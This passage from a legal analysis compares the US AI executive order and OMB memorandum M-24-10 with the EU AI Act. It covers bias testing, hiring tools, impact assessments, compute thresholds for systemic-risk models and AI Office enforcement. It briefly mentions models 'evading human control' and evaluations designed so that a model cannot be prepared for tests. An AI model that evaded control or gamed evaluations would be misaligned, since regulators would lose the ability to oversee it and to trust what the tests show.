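The agency then tests the tool in realistic conditions. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 2% of honest claimants in one racial group and 6% in another. The memorandum set no threshold for a "significant" disparity, but a threefold difference in the risk of losing a payment would be hard to dismiss. The agency might retrain the model, or have a caseworker check every flag before payment stops. If neither measure adequately reduced the risk of unlawful discrimination, the agency would have to stop using the tool for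 these decisions.

Some of the other duties are weaker when the agency uses AI to detect fraud. The agency does not have to consult the people it is investigating, though it should consider consulting civil-society groups or academics. It also does not have to let claimants opt out, since a fraudster would do so, but this exception covers only AI used "solely" to prevent, detect or investigate fraud. If the agency used the same model to decide who was eligible for benefits, it would have to offer a human alternative where practicable.

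The agency must notify a claimant whose payment stops because of the tool, and the notice must include a way to contact the agency and information on any right to appeal. The agency may delay the notice during an active law-enforcement investigation. It can use its existing appeals process for the human review.

If the agency sent no notice, the claimant could not sue it for violating the memorandum, because the memorandum created no rights for the public. The claimant would have to rely on other law, such as the constitutional guarantee of due process. A state agency using the same tool would not have had to follow the memorandum, even if federal money paid for the benefits. Young only encouraged federal agencies to consider the minimum practices when setting criteria for grants and other financial assistance.

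### What the agencies produced

On 2 May 2024, five days after the order's deadline, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD 2024) announced two guidance documents that the order had requested, one on tenant screening and one on targeted housing advertisements.

Tenant-screening companies collect credit, eviction and criminal records and often tell a landlord whether to accept an applicant. In its screening document, HUD (2024) warned that their reports tend to include eviction cases regardless of who won, and that AI can hide the reason for a rejection from both landlord and applicant. A landlord who outsources screening remains responsible for discriminatory decisions. The screening company can also be liable, because the Fair Housing Act prohibits discriminatory outcomes without limiting who can be responsible for them. Two federal courts had accepted claims against screening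 companies in certain circumstances, although one later found that the plaintiff had not proved that the company made housing unavailable.

The guidance was not itself binding. Landlords did not break the law merely by ignoring HUD's recommended practices, and courts could accept or reject HUD's reading of the statute. But landlords and software companies could use the guidance to see what HUD's investigators were likely to object to, and rejected tenants could draw on it for arguments in a complaint.

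The health department's nondiscrimination rule was much stronger. HHS's *Notice of Final Rule* (2024), which government lawyers filed in a pending lawsuit that April, describes it as a revision of the regulations under section 1557, the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination in health programmes. According to the law firm Crowell's summary, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, hospitals, other healthcare providers and health insurers must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use AI and other decision-support tools in patient care. Because the rule is a regulation under a statute, it is legally binding, and revoking Biden's order could not repeal it.

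However, the National Law Review reports that the department had already proposed the rule on 4 August 2022, almost fifteen months before Biden signed the order. Officials had become concerned about possible bias in the AI that states used in their plans for rationing care during the COVID-19 pandemic. The order gave the department further reason to finish the rule, but the legal authority for it came entirely from the Affordable Care Act.

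M-24-10 also led agencies to publish compliance plans, such as the Small Business Administration's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024). The AI in Government Act required agencies to publish these plans, but the memorandum gave the public no right to enforce them.

### The links between the order's two halves

Section 2 of the order set out eight principles that agencies had to follow, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", when they carried out the order. The first was that AI must be safe and secure, and it mentioned biotechnology and cybersecurity. The fourth was that AI policy must be consistent with advancing equity and civil rights. The Commerce Department was therefore supposed to consider civil rights even when it questioned the developers of the most capable models.

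The principle had little visible effect on Commerce's proposed reporting rule, which did not list discrimination among its subjects. Section 2 set no specific task or deadline that would have led to its inclusion.

The order's definition of red-teaming covered discriminatory outputs, which made it a more practical link. Young used this definition in her advice on buying generative AI. She encouraged agencies to require test results from suppliers, "particularly for dual-use foundation models", and to have red teams look for discriminatory as well as unsafe or deceptive outputs. A company selling a highly capable model to the government might therefore have had to show results on both bias and dangerous outputs under the same contract. But this was a recommendation, and it could affect only companies that wanted federal contracts.

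The two halves also shared some institutions. NIST, which was to write the red-teaming guidelines, also had to help agencies apply the minimum practices. A new White House AI Council brought the Attorney General and the housing and labour secretaries together with the secretaries of defence and commerce. These arrangements could help officials coordinate, but they did not make either half depend on the other. Commerce could survey AI developers without HUD's help, and HUD did not need to know how much compute a model had used to explain the Fair Housing Act. In practice, the halves were linked mainly by the order itself, which Trump could revoke without treating them differently.

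## The AI Act's protections for fundamental rights

Biden's order told federal agencies how to use existing civil-rights laws. The EU's legislators wrote new duties for companies and public bodies, modelling most of them on safety rules for products such as toys, lifts and machinery. For example, a developer of hiring software must assess and document its risks before selling it. Most of these duties start on 2 December 2027. The 2026 amendment changed some details of the text adopted in 2024.

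### A market law that protects rights

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and the Charter of Fundamental Rights adds no powers. The preamble of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) therefore cites two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union as the Act's legal basis. Article 114 lets the EU harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely between member states, and Article 16 concerns the protection of personal data.

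Most of the Act rests on Article 114. The legislators point out in the preamble that some member states had already considered their own AI rules, and argue that differing rules could fragment the market. Article 16 is the basis only for some restrictions on law enforcement, covering remote biometric identification (such as matching faces in a crowd against a database), biometric categorisation and assessing the risk posed by individuals.

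Article 1 reflects this legal basis by putting the functioning of the internal market first and adding a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Because the aim is a single market, member states generally cannot add restrictions on the development, sale or use of AI unless the Act allows them. An exception in Article 2, which matters for hiring, lets member states keep or introduce laws that better protect workers when employers use AI.

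The Act is modeled on the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common approach to product safety. Under this framework, a law sets essential requirements, the manufacturer checks that its product meets them and attaches a CE mark, and national authorities inspect products on the market. Kaminski (2026), explaining the Act to American lawyers, describes this regime as the Act's core and the rules on general-purpose models as a later addition that departs from it. The Act leaves existing law on discrimination, employment and data protection in place, including people's right to compensation.

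### Banned uses

Article 5 bans AI practices that the legislators considered unacceptable. The 2024 text contained eight bans:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause significant harm;
- exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, with similar effects;
- social scoring that leads to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context;
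- predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to deduce characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation;
- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places.

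A company that breaks one of these bans faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Some of the bans have exceptions. Police may use real-time identification to look for missing people and certain victims, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes. National law must allow this use, and a judge or independent authority must approve it, though in an emergency police can request approval up to 24 hours after starting.

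The AI Act bans tools that predict crime based solely on a personality profile. A tool that combines the profile with other evidence, such as past offences, can be legal as a high-risk system. The EU banned some forms of predictive policing and emotion recognition and regulated others, whereas OMB had refused to ban these uses in US agencies.

### High-risk uses and the self-exemption

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, is also high-risk. The employment entry covers software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. The annex does not list tenant screening, one of the two subjects of HUD's guidance under the US order, although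 it would cover software that scores a tenant's creditworthiness.

Under Article 6(3), a developer can decide that its system is not high-risk even though Annex III lists the use. The system must pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
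- detect patterns in past human decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result;
- prepare for an assessment that falls under Annex III.

This exemption gives developers an incentive to understate what their products do. A company could call its software "preparatory" even if recruiters rarely look beyond the shortlist it prepares. In a press release, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) called for a clear and narrow reading of the exemption and asked the Commission to revise the rules if companies misuse it.

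The legislators anticipated some misuse of the exemption. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Under the 2024 text, a developer that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. A national authority can overrule the developer, and can fine a developer that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. But the authority has to find the system first, and a developer's summary of its own product may not make a wrong classification obvious.

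The profiling rule removes much of the danger in hiring. EU data-protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, such as by predicting their performance at work. Software that ranks candidates fits that definition, but software that only converts CVs into a common format probably does not, so its developer could claim the exemption.

### A hiring tool under the Act

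Suppose a software company develops a tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100, and a supermarket chain uses the scores to decide whom to interview. Under the Act, the software company is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer.

Article 9 requires the software company to run a risk management system throughout the tool's life. The company must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and act to reduce them. For example, if past recruiters preferred candidates without career breaks, the tool might give lower scores to women who had taken parental leave. The company must also test the tool before selling it, using metrics and thresholds set in advance.

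The company must then judge the remaining risk to be "acceptable". The Act does not specify how large a difference between men's and women's scores would be unacceptable. It also limits the company's duty to risks the company can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

Article 10 requires the company's training and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The company must examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures to prevent or reduce them.

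To find some of these biases, the company needs to know applicants' ethnic origin or disabilities, which EU data-protection law treats as especially sensitive. The 2024 text let developers use such data as an exception when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They had to restrict access to the data and delete it after correcting the bias. Developers using the EU rule could therefore find disparities that a US agency, testing with the data it already had, would miss.

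The software company must also design the tool so that recruiters can understand its scores and override them. The instructions must state the tool's accuracy and known risks, but they must describe its performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". The company then checks its own compliance, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and registers the tool. No outside body examines a hiring tool before it goes on sale. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessment.

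The supermarket chain has its own duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the tool, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool. If the chain has reason to think the tool endangers applicants' rights, it must stop using it and inform the software company and the national authority.

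The chain also has to report serious incidents, which the Act defines to include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Evidence that the tool had unlawfully discriminated could require a report. The chain can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover, whichever is higher, for ignoring its duties under Article 26.

A rejected applicant can then use Article 86, which gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it harms their rights. The chain has to explain more than the score. If a recruiter automatically rejected everyone below 70, the applicant should learn that. However, the applicant is not entitled to a new decision under this article.

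Under Article 85, anyone who thinks a company has broken the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the Act does not require it to rule on the applicant's case or award compensation. To seek a ruling or compensation, the applicant would need to bring a claim under discrimination law, where the explanation could serve as evidence.

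The applicant could also approach a national equality body. Article 77 gives public bodies that enforce rights law access to the documents companies keep under the Act, when their work requires it. If the documents do not show whether the tool discriminated, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. This may be the applicant's best protection, since one person cannot show from a single rejection that a tool favours men, but an equality body could examine the test results for thousands of applicants.

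### The same applicant under the US order

In 2024, an applicant rejected by a private American employer could sue under the Civil Rights Act, but Biden's order added very little to that protection. An applicant to a federal agency had more protection under OMB's memorandum.

| | EU AI Act | Private US employer under the order | US federal agency under OMB's memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool | None required | Agency had to notify people of adverse decisions |
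| Explanation | Right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | None required | Notice with contact details and any right to appeal |
| Human review | Not in the AI Act, but data-protection law covers some fully automated decisions | None required | Where practicable |
| Bias testing | Developer must examine and test before sale | None required | Agency had to test for significant disparities |

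The memorandum was stronger than the Act in one respect, because it offered human review as well as notice. Unlike the memorandum, Article 86 of the Act gives the affected person a direct right, so an applicant could plausibly rely on it in a national court.

### How the impact assessment shrank

The supermarket chain does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 requires one from public bodies and from private companies that provide public services, for all uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure. Other private companies need one only if they use AI to score creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. A public hospital would need an assessment for the same hiring tool, even though the supermarket chain might reject many more people.

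The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include this duty. The European Parliament added it to its negotiating position in June 2023, in a much stronger form. Its version covered private as well as public deployers of high-risk systems, again except in critical infrastructure. A deployer that could not produce a detailed plan to reduce the harms it had identified would have had to refrain from using the system. Larger deployers would also have had to involve, as far as possible, representatives of the people affected, and give bodies such as equality authorities six weeks to respond.

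The December 2023 deal between Parliament and the Council exempted most private employers from the duty to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights. It also dropped the rule against going ahead without a plan to reduce the harms, and made consultation a suggestion in the preamble. Under the final Article 27, a deployer describes how, when and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected and what specific harms they face. It also describes human oversight and what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority but does not need the authority's approval.

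The penalties for breaching Article 27 are also less certain than those for a deployer's other duties. The article is not on the list of provisions that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. National governments must set penalties for breaches of the Act, so they could still punish a deployer that ignored Article 27, but the penalties might vary between countries.

*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. *Proposing PaFRIA*, a preprint, sets out a voluntary way for deployers to involve affected people. That could improve assessments by deployers who already take rights seriously, but others can still write theirs without speaking to anyone affected.

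### Do product-safety rules suit fundamental rights?

Before the Act became law, the legal scholars Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit warned in a working paper, *The EU AI Act* (2022), that combining product safety with rights protection could fail if the legislators overlooked the structural differences between the two. They developed the argument in a journal article of the same name (2025), which analyses the Act through three ideas from research on law and technology: the pacing problem, the regulatory lens and institutional path dependence.

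The pacing problem is that technology tends to change faster than law. For example, if a harmful use fell outside the eight areas in Annex III, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to cover it. Cabral argues in the Nordic Journal of European Law that the Act lacks adequate means of reviewing the list and that this may put people's rights at further risk.

Product-safety law is designed for a finished object that the manufacturer can test before sale, but discrimination in hiring also depends on how the employer uses a hiring tool. The same scoring tool could have little effect on women at a company that interviews everyone who scores above 40, but exclude most of them at a company with a cut-off of 80. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring employers to monitor the tool, but a supermarket chain does not have to assess its own cut-off for discrimination before using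 it. Kaminski similarly examines what follows from treating AI systems as products rather than as bureaucratic processes.

Institutions tend to continue as they began (path dependence), so national authorities with long experience of unsafe toys and machines may be slow to recognise indirect discrimination. The Act requires them to inform and cooperate with rights bodies when they identify a risk to fundamental rights, but this would help only if they recognised the risk.

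The Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, causes a further difficulty. An engineer can use injury records to estimate how often a machine will break someone's finger and how bad the injury will be, but no comparable measure exists for the harm of having software judge one's personality from a video. A small probability of a serious rights violation may also look acceptable when spread over a million people, although the violation is no less serious for the person who suffers it. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls the Act's language of acceptable remaining risk "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights".

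This objection is stronger for some rights than for others. EU discrimination law already allows an employer to justify a rule that disadvantages a group, if the rule is a necessary and proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Judges therefore weigh harms in ordinary discrimination cases too. But they decide in public, after hearing from the person affected, whereas a developer judges the remaining risk of its own tool before that person knows the tool exists.

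Technical standards add to the concern about who makes these judgements. Under the Act, developers who follow European standards are presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover, so the committees writing the standards can influence how companies measure bias. Kaminski calls the Act a "legal exoskeleton" around a softer core of technical standards, and sees threats to both the law's substance and its legitimacy.

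*Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes fundamental rights as an unusual addition to the health and safety aims of product law. It also reports the opposing view that rights should be part of writing AI standards, and perhaps even of designing the systems. Without standards, each developer would have to interpret the Act's broad requirements alone. If the standards do too little for fundamental rights, the Commission can issue its own specifications, but only after the normal process has failed.

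The best defence of the product-safety approach is that it can prevent discrimination. Rejected applicants rarely know how others were scored, so they may never suspect they have a claim. The Act makes the developer look for bias before anyone has been rejected. People also keep their existing rights under discrimination law, so weaknesses in the Act do not reduce that protection. Article 82 also lets authorities demand changes to a CE-marked system that complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights.

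*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) accepts that methods for managing risks to rights are less mature than those for managing risks to health and safety, and argues that regulators must learn quickly. It leaves some basic questions open, such as whether all Charter rights will be equally protected and how much weight impact assessments will have in enforcement. Authorities cannot learn much from enforcing the high-risk duties until December 2027.

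### The national-security exclusion

None of these protections apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as government agencies. An intelligence service could use a tool to assess people's political views without carrying out an impact assessment, and those people could not ask for an explanation under Article 86.

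The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the legislators had limited room to do otherwise. The word "exclusively" also narrows the exclusion, so if an intelligence service shared a facial-recognition system with the police for ordinary investigations, the Act would cover the police's use. But governments have an incentive to define national security broadly, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to challenge them. Biden's order had a similar gap, although it directed officials to write separate safeguards for national-security systems. The AI Act leaves any such safeguards to other laws, mostly national ones.

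### The draft template of November 2026

Even organisations that want to comply may not know how to assess risks to rights. FRA (2025) found that many people who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess or reduce these risks systematically, and have little awareness of the different rights that AI can affect.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) advises EU-funded researchers. According to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, the method for EU-funded researchers rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or an average across rights. Small effects on other rights therefore cannot mask a severe effect on privacy. This answers part of the criticism about measuring rights, but Mantelero's document is not official EU guidance and creates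 no obligations.

Article 27 also requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to produce a template for deployers. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a draft on 16 November 2026. The AI Office wrote the draft with help from FRA, following the order of topics in Article 27. Deployers will have to use the final version and send the results to their market surveillance authority. The Commission also plans an online tool for filling in the template.

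*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that a draft explanatory notice accompanies the template. The notice covers who must carry out an assessment, when, and how the assessment relates to the developer's duties. It could settle borderline cases, such as which private companies count as providing public services, but only an amendment to Article 27 could extend the duty to the supermarket chain.

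The AI Office invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to test the draft on one of their own systems. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, less than eleven months before the first assessments become compulsory.

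## The AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk

The AI Act's duties for companies that build general-purpose models already apply, and the Commission can fine companies that break them. Most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added them during the negotiations, in a separate chapter with its own thresholds, regulator and fines.

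### How a bill about uses acquired rules on models

The 2021 proposal based a developer's duties on a system's intended use. A start-up that turned a general-purpose model into a hiring tool would therefore have had to meet all the high-risk duties, even though it had not chosen the training data and often could not retrain the model.

The national governments tried to fix this first. The negotiating position that the Council adopted on 6 December 2022 would have required developers of "general purpose AI systems" to meet the high-risk requirements if customers might use their systems for high-risk purposes. The Commission would have had 18 months to adapt the requirements to such systems. A developer could have avoided them by excluding, in good faith, every high-risk use in its instructions. The governments had largely settled this text before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. They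 still treated a general-purpose system as risky only because of the uses listed in the bill, so their text did not deal with a model that could help someone build a weapon.

ChatGPT shifted the negotiations towards the models themselves and, according to *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025), nearly derailed the bill. On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position that added Article 28b on "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The developer would also have had to examine the training data for bias, involve independent experts in testing and register the model in an EU database. These duties would have applied to every foundation model, regardless of training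 compute.

By autumn 2023, negotiators were discussing tiers, with the strictest duties only for the most capable models. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on foundation models altogether. They argued in a joint paper that the risks come from how people use AI, so the Act should regulate uses rather than the technology. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would have published descriptions of their models' capabilities and limits, and would at first have faced no penalties for breaking the code. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two start-ups that hoped to compete with the American companies, had lobbied against strict rules.

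The three governments were right that a model cannot harm a job applicant until somebody uses it. But their plan would have left smaller companies responsible for flaws in models they had not built and could not inspect. At least at first, it also offered no remedy against a developer that ignored the code. Parliament's negotiators refused to give up binding rules.

The deal of 9 December 2023 kept binding duties, with codes as a way to show compliance, but divided the duties into two tiers. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, but only developers of models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce the risks. The deal therefore dropped Parliament's proposal to require all developers of foundation models to reduce risks to fundamental rights. In the final rules on models, those rights appear mainly in the definition of systemic risk, which affects far fewer companies.

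### Which models have systemic risk

The rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission set a rough threshold of 10^23 operations for models that generate text, speech, images or video. Models with systemic risk are a much smaller subset.

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to a model's high-impact capabilities and significantly affect the EU market, because of either the model's reach or its actual or foreseeable harm. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the value chain, meaning the products and services that other companies build on the model.

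Carey points out that the AI Act's use of "systemic risk" differs from the older use in finance, where it usually means that one institution's failure could bring down others. The harms covered by the AI Act mostly come from a model's effects on society. They are also harder to estimate, because regulators have studied real financial crises but have little experience of large-scale harm from AI models.

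The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as models improve, so a model that met it in 2024 may no longer meet it two years later. Article 51 also sets a fixed threshold, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before training ends. With the notification, a developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the evidence insufficient, it rejects the argument and the extra duties apply.

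The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. Under Annex XIII, it must consider the model's size, training data, performance on benchmarks, autonomy and number of users, among other things. It must presume that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but must give new reasons.

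Carey criticises this all-or-nothing classification for abandoning the Act's principle that duties should be proportionate to risk. The developer of a model trained with slightly less than 10^25 operations might avoid four demanding duties that apply to the developer of a nearly identical model. Any numerical threshold has this problem, and the Commission can correct the worst results by designating a model below the threshold or accepting a developer's arguments that a model above it should be exempt. But a developer just below the threshold cannot easily predict whether the Commission will designate its model, which supports Carey's broader complaint that the rules create legal uncertainty.

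### Three models and two thresholds

A common formula gives a rough estimate of training compute:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A language model learns from tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how the parameters should change.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is almost four times the EU threshold but less than two-fifths of the US one.

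| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | EU threshold (10^25) | US threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Hypothetical larger model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

Some real models also exceed both thresholds. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 3 took several times 10^26 operations. xAI released the model in February 2025, about four weeks after Trump revoked the US order.

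DeepSeek-V3 shows why compute is only a rough proxy for capability. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in December 2024, and it performed close to leading American models of the time. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which greatly reduces the compute needed for training. The presumption would not apply to it, so the Commission would have to classify it as a model with systemic risk based on the model's capabilities or reach.

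The formula also leaves out the training that developers often do after the main run, such as rewarding the model for correct answers. Article 51 counts cumulative compute, so a model whose main run ended just below 10^25 could cross the threshold later.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. If the Commission kept the threshold fixed while companies trained ever larger models, the extra duties would gradually cover models that were no longer among the most advanced.

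Article 111 gives developers until 2 August 2027 to bring models into compliance if they placed them on the EU market before 2 August 2025, even if the models are above the threshold. Meta and xAI therefore have extra time for Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, but not for models they released after that date.

### The US and EU definitions compared

| | US order: dual-use foundation model | AI Act: model with systemic risk |
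|---|---|---|
| Harms in the definition | Serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety | Significant effect on the EU market through the model's reach, or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |
| Examples in the definition | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evading human control | None |
| Minimum size | Tens of billions of parameters | None |
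| General compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations, until Commerce set other conditions | More than 10^25 operations, as a presumption that the developer can rebut |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | No separate threshold |
| Unreleased models | Covered, including planned training | Largely excluded while used only for research and development |

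Only the EU definition mentions fundamental rights. A developer covered by the Act must therefore consider whether its model could cause large-scale violations of rights such as privacy or equality, as well as whether it could help someone make a weapon.

However, a threat to rights counts as a systemic risk only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities. Simple software can also discriminate against job applicants, so a developer could argue that bias in hiring does not meet this condition. This point was disputed when experts drafted the Code of Practice.

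The US order was stricter about models trained mainly on biological sequences, setting a compute threshold a hundred times lower than the EU's general one. The EU's rules may not apply to such models, because they cover only general-purpose models, which must be able to perform a wide range of tasks.

### Duties for all general-purpose models

Article 53 requires every developer of a general-purpose model to do four things:

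- keep technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

The documentation must include the model's architecture, number of parameters, training compute and energy consumption. It must also describe the training data and, where applicable, the developer's methods for detecting bias. The AI Office can therefore find out whether a developer checked for bias, but Article 53 does not require the developer to reduce any bias it finds. Most of this information stays confidential, and the public sees only the summary of the training content.

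Developers who release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence do not have to provide the first two kinds of documentation, unless the model has systemic risk. The exception for systemic risk is sensible because if an openly released model proves dangerous, its developer cannot withdraw the copies other people will have made.

Under Article 54, developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the documentation for ten years and answers questions from the authorities. If the representative has reason to think the developer is failing to meet its duties, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives the Office a possible source of evidence about companies whose staff and records are mostly in California or China.

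### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those from the model's development, sale and use. They must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

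These duties go well beyond section 4.2 of Biden's order, which required companies to report test results that showed danger but not to reduce the danger. However, the Act does not require the Commission to approve a model before it goes on sale, and it does not define how much risk may remain after mitigation.

The duty to report incidents also connects the Act's two aims. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If a developer learned that a product built on its model had unlawfully rejected thousands of job or loan applicants, it might have to report this to the AI Office. But it may never find out, because the employer or bank using the product has the evidence.

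Developers can use the Code of Practice to show that they meet both Article 53 and Article 55. Those who do not follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Unlike following a European standard, following the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance. The recitals of the 2026 amendment, in the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), give this limited effect as a reason for removing the Commission's power to approve codes through a separate legal act.

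### The Commission's powers and fines

National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, but Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through the AI Office. This prevents 27 regulators from questioning the same developer and lets the EU concentrate scarce technical staff in one place.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand any information it needs to assess whether a developer complies. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if it does not suspect the developer of breaking a rule.

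Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for a model's source code and weights, access to the servers that run it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Otherwise, the developer could see the tests and prepare the model for them. When choosing outside experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

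Article 93 lets the Commission require changes, restrict a model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled. In the 2024 text, the provision that lets the Commission order a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54 does not mention Article 55. The Commission must evaluate a model and find a serious and substantiated concern before it can order measures against a systemic risk, but it can fine a developer for breaking Article 55 without an evaluation.

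In an emergency, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market temporarily, even before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs initial evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. By comparison, the maximum fine for refusing to answer Commerce's questions under the Defense Production Act was $10,000.

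The Commission can fine a developer that breaks its duties, withholds information, refuses access to a model or ignores an order, but only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

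People harmed by a model have less influence over this process than companies that build on the model. Article 89 gives these companies a specific right to complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a complaint tool for everyone, but the tool covers AI systems that the Office supervises, not the models. The publication also announced a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI companies.

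Carey argues that separating models from systems leaves a gap. A developer may assess its model in general terms, while the harm occurs in a product that the high-risk list does not cover. The AI Office has power over systems that a company builds on its own model, so the Office can examine OpenAI's chatbot as well as the model behind it. This reduces the problem, but does not help much when another company builds the product.

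### The first requests for information

The Commission could not investigate companies, order corrections or impose fines under these rules until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining these powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. He contrasts the requests with the Office's very cooperative approach before August. The Office now expects companies to have prepared their documentation, appointed a representative and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

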